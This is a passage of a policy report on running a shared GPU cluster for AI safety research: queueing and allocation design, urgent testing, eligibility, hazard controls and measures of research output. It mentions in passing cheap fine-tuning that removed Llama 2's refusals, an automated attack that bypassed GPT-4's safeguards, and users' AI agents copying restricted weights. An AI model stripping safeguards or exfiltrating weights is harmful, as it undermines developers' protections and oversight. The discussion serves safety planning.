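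The government's share can only be guessed at. Isambard-AI would supply about 38 million GPU-hours a year at 80% utilisation. The two large research calls, in November 2025 and mid-2026, offered 8 million each. Together they equal about 42% of Isambard-AI's yearly supply, though some of the first call's time was on Dawn. The rest of Isambard-AI's time has to cover the small routes, start-ups, the AI Security Institute and everything else.

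The Institute already has guaranteed time and outside safety groups do not, so a donor paying for a safety cluster has little reason to reserve time for the Institute.

### Why a fuller machine means longer waits

In the roadmap, the government complained that Britain's allocation processes had put utilisation ahead of results. Managers have an obvious reason to do that. At 95% utilisation the 5,000-GPU machine would supply 41.6 million GPU-hours a year, 19% more than at 80%, and the cost per used GPU-hour would fall from $3.85 to $3.24. But users would wait much longer. For a single queue in which one job runs at a time:

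Mean wait = service time × u ÷ (1 − u)

At 80% utilisation, the mean wait is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4 times the average job's run time. At 95%, it is 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19 times. Waits grow as the machine fills because jobs arrive irregularly, and a nearly full machine has little spare time to clear the backlog after a busy spell.

High utilisation hurts research in which people run something, look at the result and change it, because each job waits longer to start. If every job takes an hour, an AI agent that submits a new job as soon as the last one finishes would complete about 33 runs a week at 80% utilisation and 8 at 95%. The machine would do 19% more work, but that project would move at about a quarter of the speed.

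The wait also depends on the average service time of all jobs in the queue, so a short job waits as long as a long one. If the average job takes 12 hours, someone with a ten-minute test waits two days at 80% utilisation and nine and a half days at 95%.

The formula assumes that jobs arrive at random but at a steady average rate, that their lengths follow an exponential distribution (many short jobs and a few very long ones), and that the machine runs them in order of arrival. It also assumes that nobody withdraws a job while waiting, and that the queue has been running long enough for average waits to stabilize.

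A real cluster runs many jobs at once, which makes waits much shorter. The table compares the single queue with a machine split into ten blocks of 500 GPUs, where each job takes one block and the other assumptions still hold.

| Utilisation | Mean wait, single queue | Mean wait, ten blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 service time | Under 0.01 |
| 80% | 4 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.7 |
| 95% | 19 | 1.7 |

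With ten blocks, waits are tolerable at 80% utilization but eight times longer at 95%, compared with about five times longer in the single queue. Waits on real clusters are longer still because people submit more jobs before conference deadlines, some jobs run for weeks, and the scheduler has to leave GPUs idle while it gathers enough for a large job. The formula is therefore useful for estimating how fast waits grow, but it predicts their length poorly.

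Any utilisation target also depends on how the operators count nodes. NERSC's *Perlmutter Utilization* (2026) reports on the main machine at the Department of Energy's supercomputing centre in Berkeley. Over one period in early 2026, average utilisation was 82.7% of a fixed 1,792 nodes, or 89.0% of a daily node count that was usually about 1,664. The single-queue formula gives waits of 4.8 service times for the first figure and 8.1 for the second.

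### A division for the 5,000-GPU machine

The division below uses the size limits from the review design.

| Use | Share | GPU-hours a year | Roughly what that supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large projects, over 1 million GPU-hours | 30% | 10.5 million | 7 awards of 1.4 million |
| Medium projects, 10,000 to 1 million | 30% | 10.5 million | 240 awards averaging 44,000 |
| Permanent testing team | 20% | 7 million | Tests of 20 models and some repeated experiments |
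| Small and exploratory runs, up to 10,000 | 10% | 3.5 million | 350 awards of 10,000 |
| Urgent work | 5% | 1.75 million | 5 full tests of a new model |
| Director's reserve | 5% | 1.75 million | Top-ups, and ideas that divide the reviewers |

The Department of Energy gives 60% of machine time to its largest projects because almost no other machine can run them. Safety groups can rent GPUs, but they would struggle to rent 1,000 connected ones for two months because cloud companies want commitments of several years. That justifies a large share for big projects, though I'd keep it well below 60% because few safety groups are ready to use an award worth $5.4 million, and even a 30% share would go to just seven teams. Somebody who thinks that findings from small models rarely carry over to large ones could reasonably double that 30%.

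A shared machine should also keep time for small runs, even though cloud companies readily sell eight GPUs for an afternoon, because most academics in the 2024 survey had no cloud budget and the review design relies on small awards for trial runs. The US programmes do this through the director's reserve, which teams at the two leadership laboratories can use to test their software before they apply to INCITE. NERSC's *Allocations Overview and Eligibility* likewise puts its director's reserve at 10%.

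Small runs also need their own GPUs. If the operators set aside 750 GPUs, or 15% of the machine, for the 3.5 million GPU-hours of small runs, those GPUs would be 53% busy, and the mean wait in a single queue would be about 1.1 service times. Limiting each job to, say, four hours would keep the service time short. The other 4,250 GPUs would have to be 85% busy for the whole machine to supply 35 million GPU-hours. That load is acceptable for projects that run for weeks.

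The drawback is that nearly half of the 750 GPUs would be idle at any moment. The operators can fill the idle GPUs with background jobs that the scheduler may stop whenever a small run arrives. The machine can then be almost full with barely any added delay for other users. INCITE does something similar by letting projects that have used their whole award keep submitting jobs at a lower priority.

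### Urgent tests

Suppose a company plans to publish a model's weights in ten days and offers them to outside testers now. The full set of tests described earlier takes 300,000 GPU-hours per model. That is less than 1% of the machine's yearly capacity, but finishing in a week takes about 1,790 GPUs, more than a third of the machine. Reserving only a number of GPU-hours for urgent work would not help here, because other people's jobs would be running on the GPUs.

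Keeping 1,790 GPUs idle all year in case of an emergency would waste about $48 million. Interrupting other jobs is much cheaper. If every job saves its progress once an hour, stopping 1,790 GPUs loses about half an hour of work on each, or 900 GPU-hours in total, worth about $3,400. Interruptions also delay the affected teams, so the operators should stop background jobs first and then the large projects with the most distant deadlines.

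Both countries have precedents for prioritising urgent work. The British government reserves the right to pause AI Open Access projects for urgent national needs, with as much notice as it can give. In 2020 the US ALCC programme, which covers national emergencies, supplied 2.3 million node-hours on Summit to 21 COVID-19 projects. INCITE projects used 22.5 million node-hours on Summit that year. If that was INCITE's full 60% share, the COVID-19 projects received about 6% of the machine's time, close to the 5% proposed here for much less dramatic emergencies.

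The harder problem is keeping ordinary work out of the urgent share. A usable rule is that work counts as urgent only if its deadline is outside the applicant's control and the result would be much less useful afterward. A model release or a newly discovered flaw in a model already in use would qualify, but a conference deadline would not. The director could decide within a day and publish the list of urgent awards every quarter. Unused urgent time should go to background jobs rather than carry over to the next quarter.

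Time reserved for urgent work would be less useful for models whose weights stay private, because the tests would run on the developer's own hardware and the shared cluster could do only supporting work, such as scoring the answers.

### Time that teams win and don't use

Many teams start slowly. Near the end of the first quarter of 2024, over half the projects at Berkeley had used less than 8% of their time for the year, and more than a fifth had used none (NERSC, 2024). By 1 October, 24% of projects had already used at least 90% of their original GPU award, another 40% were on course to do so, and over a third were behind, according to NERSC's *Allocation Reductions*.

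The Berkeley centre moves time from slow projects to others during the year. In 2024 it took back half the difference between what a project had planned to use by a given date and what it had used. Under that rule, a safety team that planned to use 100,000 GPU-hours by the middle of its project and used 40,000 would lose 30,000. The centre exempted exploratory projects, which is sensible because the pace of an experiment that may fail in the first week is hard to plan.

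ALCC's newer rules, described in the DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*, cut unused time in steps. On 1 March 2027, a project that has used less than 25% of its time will lose half of what remains, and one that has used between 25% and 50% will lose a quarter. If two teams each have 1 million node-hours, one that has used 249,000 will lose 375,500, and one that has used 251,000 will lose 187,250. The first team could therefore save about 188,000 node-hours by running 2,000 node-hours of useless jobs. The Berkeley formula has no such jump, so a safety cluster should copy it.

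A safety cluster could also release time in stages. According to Startup Mag, an earlier British route for medium-sized projects gave teams new to the machines a trial month. To get the rest of their time, they had to show during that month that they could use it, for example by consuming at least 10,000 GPU-hours. A test like that identifies stuck teams while staff can still help them, but a target for hours consumed also encourages waste. I'd ask for a working run at the planned scale instead.

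Small awards can expire after three months. With monthly rounds, the expiry dates would be spread over the year, which avoids the rush that comes when every project's time ends on the same day. Once the operators have a year of usage records, they can award more time than the machine has. If teams typically use 80% of what they win, awards of about 44 million GPU-hours would fill a capacity of 35 million.

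### Signs of a bad division

The simplest sign that machine time is poorly divided is a large difference in oversubscription between small and large projects. If small requests total six times the time available for them and large requests only 1.2 times, the operators are accepting most large projects and turning away good small ones. They should shift only a few percentage points of machine time each year, so that teams gain little by inflating their requests.

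A cluster of requests just below a limit, at 9,900 or 990,000 GPU-hours for example, would mean that teams are sizing their projects to suit the review rather than the science. Usage records also show whether large projects needed a large machine. If a team with 1.4 million GPU-hours never ran a job on more than 64 GPUs at once, it was using time meant for work that couldn't run elsewhere.

For small runs, the operators should publish the typical wait and the waits of the slowest tenth of jobs, alongside how long the jobs run. If a ten-minute test usually waits six hours, the cluster is failing its small users, even if it is 95% busy. The clearest sign of this may be that groups with free time on the cluster start paying a cloud company for quick experiments.

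If nobody has used the urgent share of machine time for a year, either the rule for granting it is too strict or testers don't know the share exists. If the same two teams use it every month, it has become an ordinary allocation that skips review, and the operators should make those teams apply like everyone else.

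## Deciding which uses to allow and what users owe in return

A team that wins GPU-hours pays nothing for them, so the operators must decide what to ask for in return and which uses to forbid. Public laboratories answered these questions for accelerators and X-ray sources long ago, but their answers apply less well to GPUs, which have many more uses than an X-ray beam.

### Publish or pay

The DOE Office of Science charges nothing for time at its user facilities if users intend to publish their results in the open literature. For proprietary research, whose results stay private, users must pay the full cost. *Aurora Experiences and ALCF Update* (Martin, 2025) describes these as two ways to "pay" for time on Argonne's supercomputers. According to Berkeley Lab's *Using National User Facilities*, the lab's staff take no part in proprietary research, and users can own any inventions they make.

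Some shared computing facilities do not allow private work. ACCESS accepts applications from companies, but only if they are prepared to publish. The terms for Isambard-AI, in the University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, let users own what they invent but require them to share useful results and forbid research for commercial gain. Those terms date from about 2023, and the British government has since offered start-ups time on the machine, so it must have relaxed or reinterpreted the ban on commercial research.

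A safety cluster should refuse proprietary work too. The DOE Office of Science requires that its facilities not compete with anything the private sector sells, and many companies sell GPU time, unlike collider time. A company buying a million GPU-hours from the 5,000-GPU machine at its cost of $3.85 per hour would save $2.9 million compared with a one-year cloud contract at $6.75. Companies would apply for the discount, and the hours they bought would be unavailable to safety researchers.

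Telescope observers also get a head start on their own data. Webb programmes of up to 130 hours get 12 months of exclusive access by default, after which anyone can download the data. According to STScI, teams can ask for three or six months instead, or none. Larger programmes get no exclusive period unless the team justifies one. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz report that 2,275 hours in Cycle 5, or 28% of the total, had no exclusive period. The ten largest programmes used 1,430 hours, so at least 845 of the 2,275 came from smaller ones. Some of those teams presumably chose to have no exclusive period, while others had applied in categories that don't offer one.

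A safety team's equivalent of telescope data is its code, experiment logs and the models it trained. Twelve months is too long to hold these back, because the models under study would be out of date by the end. A team could release them when its paper appears or six months after its award ends, whichever comes first. Teams that win more than a million GPU-hours could have three months instead of six. DOE already expects the data behind a paper to be freely available when the paper comes out, according to the University of Oregon's *DOE Data Management*.

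Facilities can require users to publish and then fail to check that they do. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department's Management of Scientific User Facilities* (2014) examined eight facilities at Oak Ridge and Brookhaven. Both laboratories had agreements requiring every non-proprietary project to report its results, but neither enforced them, and neither collected negative results. Brookhaven had also twice recorded proprietary work as non-proprietary and learned of the mistakes only when the user pointed them out. The sum at stake was small, about $1,700, but the auditors found that the laboratory relied on users to classify their work honestly.

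The easiest fix is to make each team's next award depend on its last report. The Isambard-AI grant terms apply this rule at the level of the funder, which won't consider a new application from a grant holder whose final report is overdue. On a cluster with monthly rounds, teams would notice the penalty within weeks. The report should also cover failed experiments, since otherwise another team may use its own allocation to repeat them.

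### Keeping the hours for safety research

Telescope time is useful for little except astronomy, but a researcher can use the same GPU hours to train a lie detector or to make a model better at writing code. An open cluster could therefore end up subsidising research that makes AI systems more powerful, which many donors to AI safety want to slow down.

Funders use eligibility rules to decide which uses to allow. The Center for AI Safety reserves its cluster for people working on the safety of machine-learning systems, but considers other subjects if applicants can justify their effect on safety. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a 2023 call for proposals, excluded projects that would make a system safer mainly by improving its ordinary performance, such as its accuracy on standard tasks. Under *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* from Britain's AISI, applicants who are unsure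 whether their proposal is in scope should apply anyway, and staff then decide. In *Safety Research Grants*, the AI company Thinking Machines considers how directly a proposal addresses important problems in model safety.

The NSF rule is the most precise, but it leaves a large gap. A commenter pointed out that it excludes only work that makes models safer by making them less incompetent. It might well allow a project that makes a model more aware of its own situation, or interpretability research that helps developers more than safety researchers.

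The line is hard to draw in at least three kinds of work:

- **Training methods.** Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, partly to make AI systems do what people want. It then helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use.
- **Evaluations.** A test of whether a model can carry out a long cyberattack warns the public, and it also gives developers something to train towards.
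- **Interpretability**, the study of what happens inside a network. Knowing which parts of a model matter for a task can help researchers find a hidden goal. It can also help engineers remove the other parts and make the model cheaper to run.

One paper on the Center for AI Safety's list found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" doesn't automatically learn that B is A. The finding is as useful to a company that wants to fix the flaw as it is to anyone who has to predict how models generalise.

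How much this matters depends on whether the danger comes from the computing time a project uses or from the ideas it produces. The computing time is a minor worry because the machine is tiny beside those of the AI companies, which is also why buying chips does little to slow them. Ideas can spread much further. If a project on 100 GPUs found a way to train models with 10% less computing, and the five largest American developers all used it, they would gain roughly as much as 50 machines of this size could give them. But the companies have many people looking for such savings and would probably have found this one before long. The harm is that they get it sooner, which could mean by weeks or by a year.

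Reviewers should therefore pay most attention to what a project will publish. The application form could ask what an AI company could do with the result, and whether the result would still be worth having if it made no model more capable. Reviewers should reject a project if its result would be useful to an AI company but not worth having without a gain in capabilities. They should usually approve one with a strong safety case and some commercial use, because a rule strict enough to exclude it would also exclude much interpretability research.

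### What the records can catch

The scheduler records who ran each job, on how many GPUs and for how long, which helps staff catch crude misuse. A team that promised to test finished models but runs 512 GPUs continuously for three weeks is probably training something. Staff can also spot shared accounts, or a student running jobs for a laboratory that didn't get time. Harvard's Kempner Institute (2024) responds to such jobs, and to research outside its mission, by cutting the student's access to the level of any unaffiliated student, a penalty mild enough that staff might use it. NERSC (2016) keeps the right to end a user's access entirely if, in its sole judgment, the user has broken its policies.

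The scheduler's records of chips, memory and running time can't show what a job is for. Fine-tuning a model to lie looks the same in them as fine-tuning it to write better code, so somebody has to read the code and the training data to tell the two apart.

Suppose a team uses a tenth of its jobs for something it didn't propose, and staff read 20 of its jobs chosen at random. The chance of picking at least one diverted job is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. If staff recognise a diverted job only three times in ten, the chance of catching one falls to 1 − 0.97^20, or 46%. Reading 20 jobs for each of the 240 medium awards in a year, at ten minutes per job, would take 800 hours. That is less than half of one person's working year, and an open-weight model running on the cluster could do the first pass.

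Reviewers and auditors can't catch a project that does what it promised but turns out to help capabilities more than safety. They also can't stop a researcher from learning to run large training jobs on the cluster and then joining an AI company. The funder has to accept some of this, because the alternative is to support only work that nobody else would want.

### How small the machine is

The largest telescopes and colliders are the best instruments of their kind. No company has a better infrared telescope than Webb, so astronomers with good questions apply to use it. According to Martin, the DOE's leadership computing programme likewise aims to run machines 10 to 100 times more powerful than those usually available for open science.

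A shared safety cluster would have far less computing power than AI companies have. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five developers used at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a GPU from 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that the conversion is based on how many low-precision calculations each chip can do per second. Each GPU in the 5,000-GPU machine can do roughly 2.5 times as many as an H100, so the machine is equivalent to about 12,500 H100s.

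| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | Multiple of the 5,000-GPU machine | Time to match the machine's yearly output |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 139 | 2.6 days |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 127 | 2.9 days |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 95 | 3.8 days |
| Meta | 996,000 | 80 | 4.6 days |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 49 | 7.4 days |

The estimates are rough. Google DeepMind's fleet could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and the last column assumes that everyone keeps their chips equally busy. Companies also use part of their fleets to serve customers. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between customers and research in 2025. Most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Half of that bill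 would be about 66 times the six-month cost of the 5,000-GPU machine.

The gap is widening quickly. OpenAI's fleet grew about 17-fold in the two years to December 2025, so a shared machine that started at 1% of its size would have ended at 0.06%. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts Anthropic's future spending commitments at about $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That would pay for more than 1,300 of the 5,000-GPU machines, including five years of running costs for each. Some of the money is not due for many years, but *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026), which covers a slightly later filing, reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026.

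The companies also reserve capacity years ahead, which makes short rentals of large clusters even harder to find. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* on deals that give Anthropic up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX alone through 2029.

The cluster would also lack the strongest models. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was as good at cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. That delay is serious for a researcher who wants early warning of a new danger, but it matters much less to someone studying how deception arises in models.

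### Questions that suit a small machine

The computing needed to train a language model is about six operations for each weight and each token of text:

Operations = 6 × weights × tokens

A model with 1 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens needs 6 × 10^20 operations. A current GPU performs perhaps 10^15 useful operations a second, so the run takes about 170 GPU-hours. A small award of 10,000 GPU-hours would cover about 60 such runs, enough to vary one ingredient of the training many times and see which change produces a bad behaviour. Public estimates put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. One run of that size would occupy the whole 5,000-GPU machine for about 46 days. Epoch AI estimates that a company with a million H100s could do dozens of such runs at once.

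Research on safeguards for open-weight models suits the cluster best, because researchers can download the same models as attackers. One project on the Center for AI Safety's list showed that a few hundred dollars of further training, which buys perhaps 100 GPU-hours at today's prices, could make Meta's Llama 2 refuse fewer than 1% of harmful requests. That finding came up in the US Congress.

Inspecting the internals of open-weight models also works well. So does testing supervision methods by having a weak open model check a stronger one's work, as people may have to do with systems that know more than they do. Findings sometimes carry over to closed models. For example, researchers developed an automated attack on open models, then used it to bypass GPT-4's safeguards.

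Whether a finding on one model carries over to another has to be tested each time. A lie detector that works on GLM-5.3 may fail on a Claude model, which has had different training, and the cluster's users can check only if Anthropic gives them enough access. Researchers also need a company's cooperation to study its particular model, behaviour that appears only at the largest scale, or what happens during a frontier training run, and more GPUs on a shared cluster won't replace that cooperation. A funder who cares mostly about those questions should spend the money on access and on people to use it.

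### Who may hold weights and hazardous results

DOE opens its user facilities to people of any nationality or institution. A safety cluster can do the same for most of its work, which uses models that anyone can download. Some projects will produce things that would be dangerous if misused, and those projects need narrower access rules.

| Material | Who may hold it | When the results come out |
|---|---|---|
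| Published open weights, ordinary experiments | Any user | With the paper, or six months after the award |
| Models trained to deceive, or with safeguards removed | Named team members, on the cluster only | Findings at once, weights to vetted groups on request |
| Working cyberattacks, results on biological or chemical weapons | Named people whom staff have vetted, on GPUs without internet access | After a security review, with a summary first |
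| Private weights from an AI company | Nobody on the shared cluster | Under terms agreed before the tests begin |

The last rule is strict because the low staffing plan has three people for security and accounts, while a leading company's weights would attract thieves with far greater resources, including governments. Users most lack access to models with private weights, but tests on those models should run on the developer's own hardware.

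Limits on copying files make it slow to remove a whole model. At 10 gigabytes a day, exporting the 810 gigabytes of the largest Llama 3.1 model would take 81 days. But researchers can often store the result of fine-tuning in a separate file of under a gigabyte, which a user could export within the daily limit and add to a public model to recreate the dangerous version. Users' AI agents are also a risk, because an agent with its owner's permissions can copy whatever the owner can. Agents shouldn't have access to the material in the third row unless the GPUs are cut off from the internet and staff review everything that leaves.

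Vetting should cover collaborators as well as applicants. The Isambard-AI terms require the university to check its partners before work starts, and again when the people or the risks change. A safety cluster needs that second check because half the members of a two-year project can easily change.

Teams should delay publication when the delay gives someone time to reduce the harm. If a team finds a way past the safeguards of a company's chatbot, the company can repair them, and software security researchers commonly allow 90 days for a repair before they publish. Nobody can repair an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Delay does little good in that case, so the team should publish the finding promptly but leave out the instructions for reproducing it, the training data and the altered weights. Unlike the gene sequences covered by the Bermuda agreement, new test questions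 should stay private while testers are still using them.

A shared safety cluster needs a quick way to review papers before publication. Argonne asks researchers who use its experimental AI machines to send a draft before they submit a paper, and the machines' vendors take part in the review, according to ALCF's *Publication Policy*. A safety cluster shouldn't give AI companies that role because, like the vendors, they would have an interest in what papers report about their products. Three reviewers would be enough: a member of the security staff, a safety researcher from outside the project, and a specialist in the hazard concerned. They should have two weeks to object, after which the team may publish.

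Every decision to hold back a result should have an end date, or the result will probably never be published. In the meantime, the team should give the facility its full report, and staff should count that as meeting the team's obligation to publish. Otherwise researchers would lose their next award because they had been careful, and those who most need papers, usually students, would avoid dangerous subjects or publish before anyone could ask them to wait.

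## Measuring what the equipment produced

Facilities that require users to publish have a list of the resulting papers, and most use it to show what their equipment has achieved. Funders usually see the number of papers per year, how often other researchers cite them, the cost per paper, and sometimes an estimate of the results' value in dollars. Each figure rewards something different, and none shows what researchers would have done without the equipment.

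### What the usual measures reward

Counting papers rewards small, quick projects. A large award on the 5,000-GPU machine uses as much computing time as 140 small ones, so if every award led to one paper, a director judged by the number of papers would stop making large awards.

Even counting a facility's papers is difficult. In *Do neutrons publish?*, Gutberlet, Tunger and colleagues (2018) searched a database and found 49,769 papers on research with neutron beams from 2005 to 2015, but they could match only 23,541 to facilities by the authors' addresses. Many visiting teams probably had no co-author at the facility, so counting by address favours facilities whose staff put their names on visitors' papers. A safety cluster can avoid the problem by requiring every paper to cite its award number.

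Older papers and papers on popular subjects get more citations. The neutron papers from 2005 had an average of 21 citations, those from 2013 had fewer than 7, and those from 2015 had fewer than 2. A funder deciding after three years whether to renew a cluster would be judging papers that few people had had time to cite. Citations are also spread unevenly, which an average doesn't show. Nearly 60% of the papers that Gutberlet and colleagues matched to a facility had ten citations or fewer, while at some facilities up to 10% had more than 50.

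Cost per paper depends on which costs and papers the calculation includes. Hallonsten (2014), in *How expensive is Big Science?*, calculated averages of several million dollars per paper, and *Qualifying the performance evaluation of Big Science beyond productivity, impact and costs* warns that the figure can easily reach hundreds of millions. Both articles treat such figures as absurd results of the method, not as evidence of waste.

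XSEDE, the US supercomputing programme, looks very cheap by comparison if only its own cost is counted. Snapp-Childs, Hart and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Return on Investment for Cyberinfrastructure*, put its cost to the federal government at $308.5 million over six years, during which its users reported 11,233 papers, or about $27,500 per paper. The same users received $4.5 billion from outside funders, and adding that money raises the figure to about $428,000. The true cost per paper is somewhere in between, because the grants also paid for work that didn't need a supercomputer.

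### What 88 facilities added

*Scientific tools and Innovation*, from April 2026, is the largest attempt to measure what facilities add to research. Zhang and colleagues took the publication lists of 88 facilities, including X-ray sources and accelerators, and matched 310,086 papers to a large database. They then collected the other papers by the same last authors, since the last author usually heads the laboratory. Of the 3.6 million papers in the combined set, 8% reported research that used a facility.

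As in their study of staff co-authors, they measured novelty by how rarely other papers cite the same pairs of journals together. A paper counted as novel if at least a tenth of its pairs were rarer than chance would predict. They measured interdisciplinarity with an index that adds up, over every pair of fields m and n in the reference list:

Interdisciplinarity = Σ (distance between m and n) × (share of references in m) × (share of references in n)

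The index is zero if all the references come from one field, and rises as they spread over more fields that are further apart.

Papers that used a facility had a 37.92% predicted chance of being novel, compared with 36.41% for other papers by the same last authors. They were only slightly more interdisciplinary (0.141 versus 0.138). In the physical sciences, which accounted for over four-fifths of the papers, interdisciplinarity was slightly lower with a facility than without one (0.1363 versus 0.1368).

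The gains were larger in fields that use such equipment less. In health research, 62.3% of papers that used a facility were novel, compared with 57.7% of those that didn't, and their interdisciplinarity index was 13% higher. In the life sciences, the gap in novelty was only 1.3 percentage points, though the index was 9% higher. The social sciences had the widest gap in novelty, 43.7% against 30.1%, but there were only 26,000 papers, and the uncertainty range for the 30.1% figure was 19% to 44%.

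The study's main strength is that it compares papers by the same author. Suppose a chemist has been last author on 20 papers, four of which used an X-ray source. The study compares those four papers with her other 16, and does the same for about 80,000 last authors. Comparing all facility papers with all other papers would mix the effect of the facility with the effect of scientists' talent and reputation, because well-known scientists win more beam time. The within-author comparison, which statisticians call an author fixed effect, cancels out anything about a scientist that stays the same from paper to paper. Scientists who always use a facility add nothing to the estimate. When Zhang and colleagues left the author effect out, their estimate of the gain in novelty was about a quarter larger, so part of the raw difference came from who uses facilities.

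But differences between one scientist's projects don't cancel out. The chemist may take her most unusual ideas to the X-ray source, and review committees may prefer unusual proposals. If 38% of the projects she took there were already unusual, against 36% of her others, the study would find roughly the same gap even if the equipment had no effect. Committees that prefer safe projects would bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Zhang and colleagues describe their result as a correlation and recommend that future studies compare successful and unsuccessful applicants.

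The novelty measure may also partly reflect the use of the equipment itself. A medical researcher who uses an X-ray source has to cite papers on X-ray methods, so her references will combine medical and physics journals whatever she discovers. That would produce large gains in measured novelty in health research and small ones in physics. Zhang and colleagues instead take this pattern as evidence that fields far from physics gain most from borrowing its tools. They also counted papers that introduced new words or phrases, which doesn't depend on references. Facility papers had about 5% higher odds of introducing a new word and 3% higher odds of introducing a new phrase, so some of the effect is probably real, but it is small.

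Novelty also isn't the same as value. A paper that cites an unusual combination of journals can still present a bad idea, and a useful paper can have a conventional reference list. For example, if a safety team showed that a widely used lie detector fails on a new model, its paper would cite the same sources as other papers on lie detectors and would probably not count as novel, so a funder who rewarded novelty would discourage that work.

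### What supercomputers returned

Studies of supercomputers have tried to measure output more directly. Apon, Ngo and colleagues (2010), in *High Performance Computing Instrumentation and Research Productivity in U.S. Universities*, used the Top 500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest computers, to identify universities that had bought large machines. They studied 193 institutions, about half of which had appeared on the list.

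A one-point increase in their measure of a university's presence on the list was associated with about 60 more papers and $2.4 million more in NSF funding that year. They could not detect an effect one year later. Two years after the increase, the estimates were 63 fewer papers and $3.1 million less funding. The estimates for all three years add up to a gain of ten papers and a loss of about $2 million in funding.

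Apon and colleagues conclude that the benefits fade quickly and that universities have to keep investing. They also point out that a good first year raises the university's own average, which makes later years look worse. The study has two larger weaknesses. It counts all of a university's papers, including those unrelated to computing, and it can't rule out that universities buy supercomputers when they are already growing. It would also be hard to repeat, because by November 2024 the list had only 15 machines that American universities had funded and owned, according to the 2025 review by Snapp-Childs and colleagues.

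The best-known return figures come from XSEDE. Stewart, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Use of accounting concepts to study research*, calculated:

Return = market price of the services delivered ÷ cost of delivering them

They did this for XSEDE's central services, such as training, user support and managing allocations, from 2014 to 2021. Where similar services were sold commercially, they used the market price. The lower estimate valued training at the price of a Microsoft Excel course, and the higher one at the price of a course in running Linux computers. Where nothing similar was sold, they asked computing centres and researchers how much staff time they would have needed without XSEDE. The return was 1.87 using the lower prices and 3.24 using the higher ones.

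One project had a large effect on the lower return figure. XSEDE staff helped speed up the software that analyses data from LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves. The faster software saved LIGO from buying about $75 million of computers, and Stewart and colleagues credited half of that saving to XSEDE. Without that credit, the lower figure falls from 1.87 to 1.61, and from 2.40 to just under 1 in the year they recorded it.

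This kind of return shows whether an organisation delivers a service more cheaply than a company would, but not whether anybody did useful research with it. In the earlier comparison of renting and owning, the 5,000-GPU machine would score 1.3 at the six-year rental price and 2.2 at the one-year price, even if every experiment on it failed.

Snapp-Childs, Hart and colleagues tried to value the results themselves, using an international accounting framework. They priced each paper at $1,475, the middle of the range of fees journals charge to make a paper free to read. This put the value of the 11,233 papers at $16.6 million, about 5% of what XSEDE cost. They valued a Nobel Prize at its prize money, and students' training at 10% of a graduate's starting salary.

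Most of the total came from two other items. In a survey, 58% of lead researchers said XSEDE had been important in winning grants, so the study counted 58% of their $4.5 billion in outside funding, or $2.6 billion, as value. It also counted $1 billion that California invested in the environment following research that used XSEDE. Because other people and facilities had contributed to these results, Snapp-Childs, Hart and colleagues calculated how much of the credit XSEDE would need to cover its cost:

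Credit needed = (cost − value due to XSEDE alone) ÷ value shared with others

On the most conservative figures, the result is ($308.5 million − $72.6 million) ÷ $3,629 million, or 6.5%. This was considered plausible because 63% of lead researchers with federal funding said they couldn't have completed their work without XSEDE.

Counting grants as a benefit treats a cost as a result, because grants are money that funders spend on research. The same goes for California's investment. The other items on the conservative list are worth $92 million, or 30 cents for each dollar spent, even if XSEDE is credited with all of it. XSEDE may still have been good value, since many scientific results have no price, but this calculation doesn't show that it was.

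The higher estimates, which bring the credit needed down to 1.04%, include up to $10 billion for lives saved. Part of the argument is that better forecasting models explain why tornadoes killed an average of 45 Americans a year from 2013 to 2022, compared with 84 a year over the previous 20 years. But the earlier period includes 2011, when tornadoes killed more than 500 people, which adds over 25 deaths a year to that period's average.

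Snapp-Childs and colleagues argue that nobody can calculate what would have happened without XSEDE. That is probably true of the whole programme, but Boudou and McKeon estimated the effect of smaller changes in computing time by studying awards that XSEDE had cut by formula.

The 2025 review also warns against confusing return with "leverage", the total value of all the work that used a facility. If a discovery needs both a telescope and a supercomputer, both facilities can report its full value as leverage, but including that value in the return on each would count it twice.

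*Application of the Cyberinfrastructure Production Function Model to R1 Institutions* (Smith, Gemmill and colleagues, 2025) estimates a production function from 86 yearly records at five large American research universities, with computing power and the pay of computing staff as the inputs. An extra 100 teraFLOPS (100 trillion calculations a second) was associated with 20 more papers and $3 million more research spending a year. An extra $100,000 in staff pay was associated with 137 more papers and $14.5 million more spending.

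Those figures can't be the effect of hiring. At that rate, the low staffing plan for the 5,000-GPU machine, which costs $6 million a year, would bring about 8,200 extra papers a year, more than the 7,649 that one of the five universities published across all subjects in 2023. Growing universities publish more papers and also hire more computing staff, so the two rise together whether or not one causes the other.

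The most informative of the five universities may be the one that Smith and colleagues treat as a problem for the model. New leaders took over there in 2017 and cut spending on computing staff for several years. Staff pay there had almost no relationship with research spending. $100,000 of pay was associated with $0.3 million of research spending, compared with $11 million to $14 million at the other four. Because the cuts followed a change of leadership, they are closer to an experiment than the steady growth elsewhere. This is only one university with 15 years of records, but it suggests that much of the apparent return on staff comes from general growth.

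### Why paper counts mislead in AI safety

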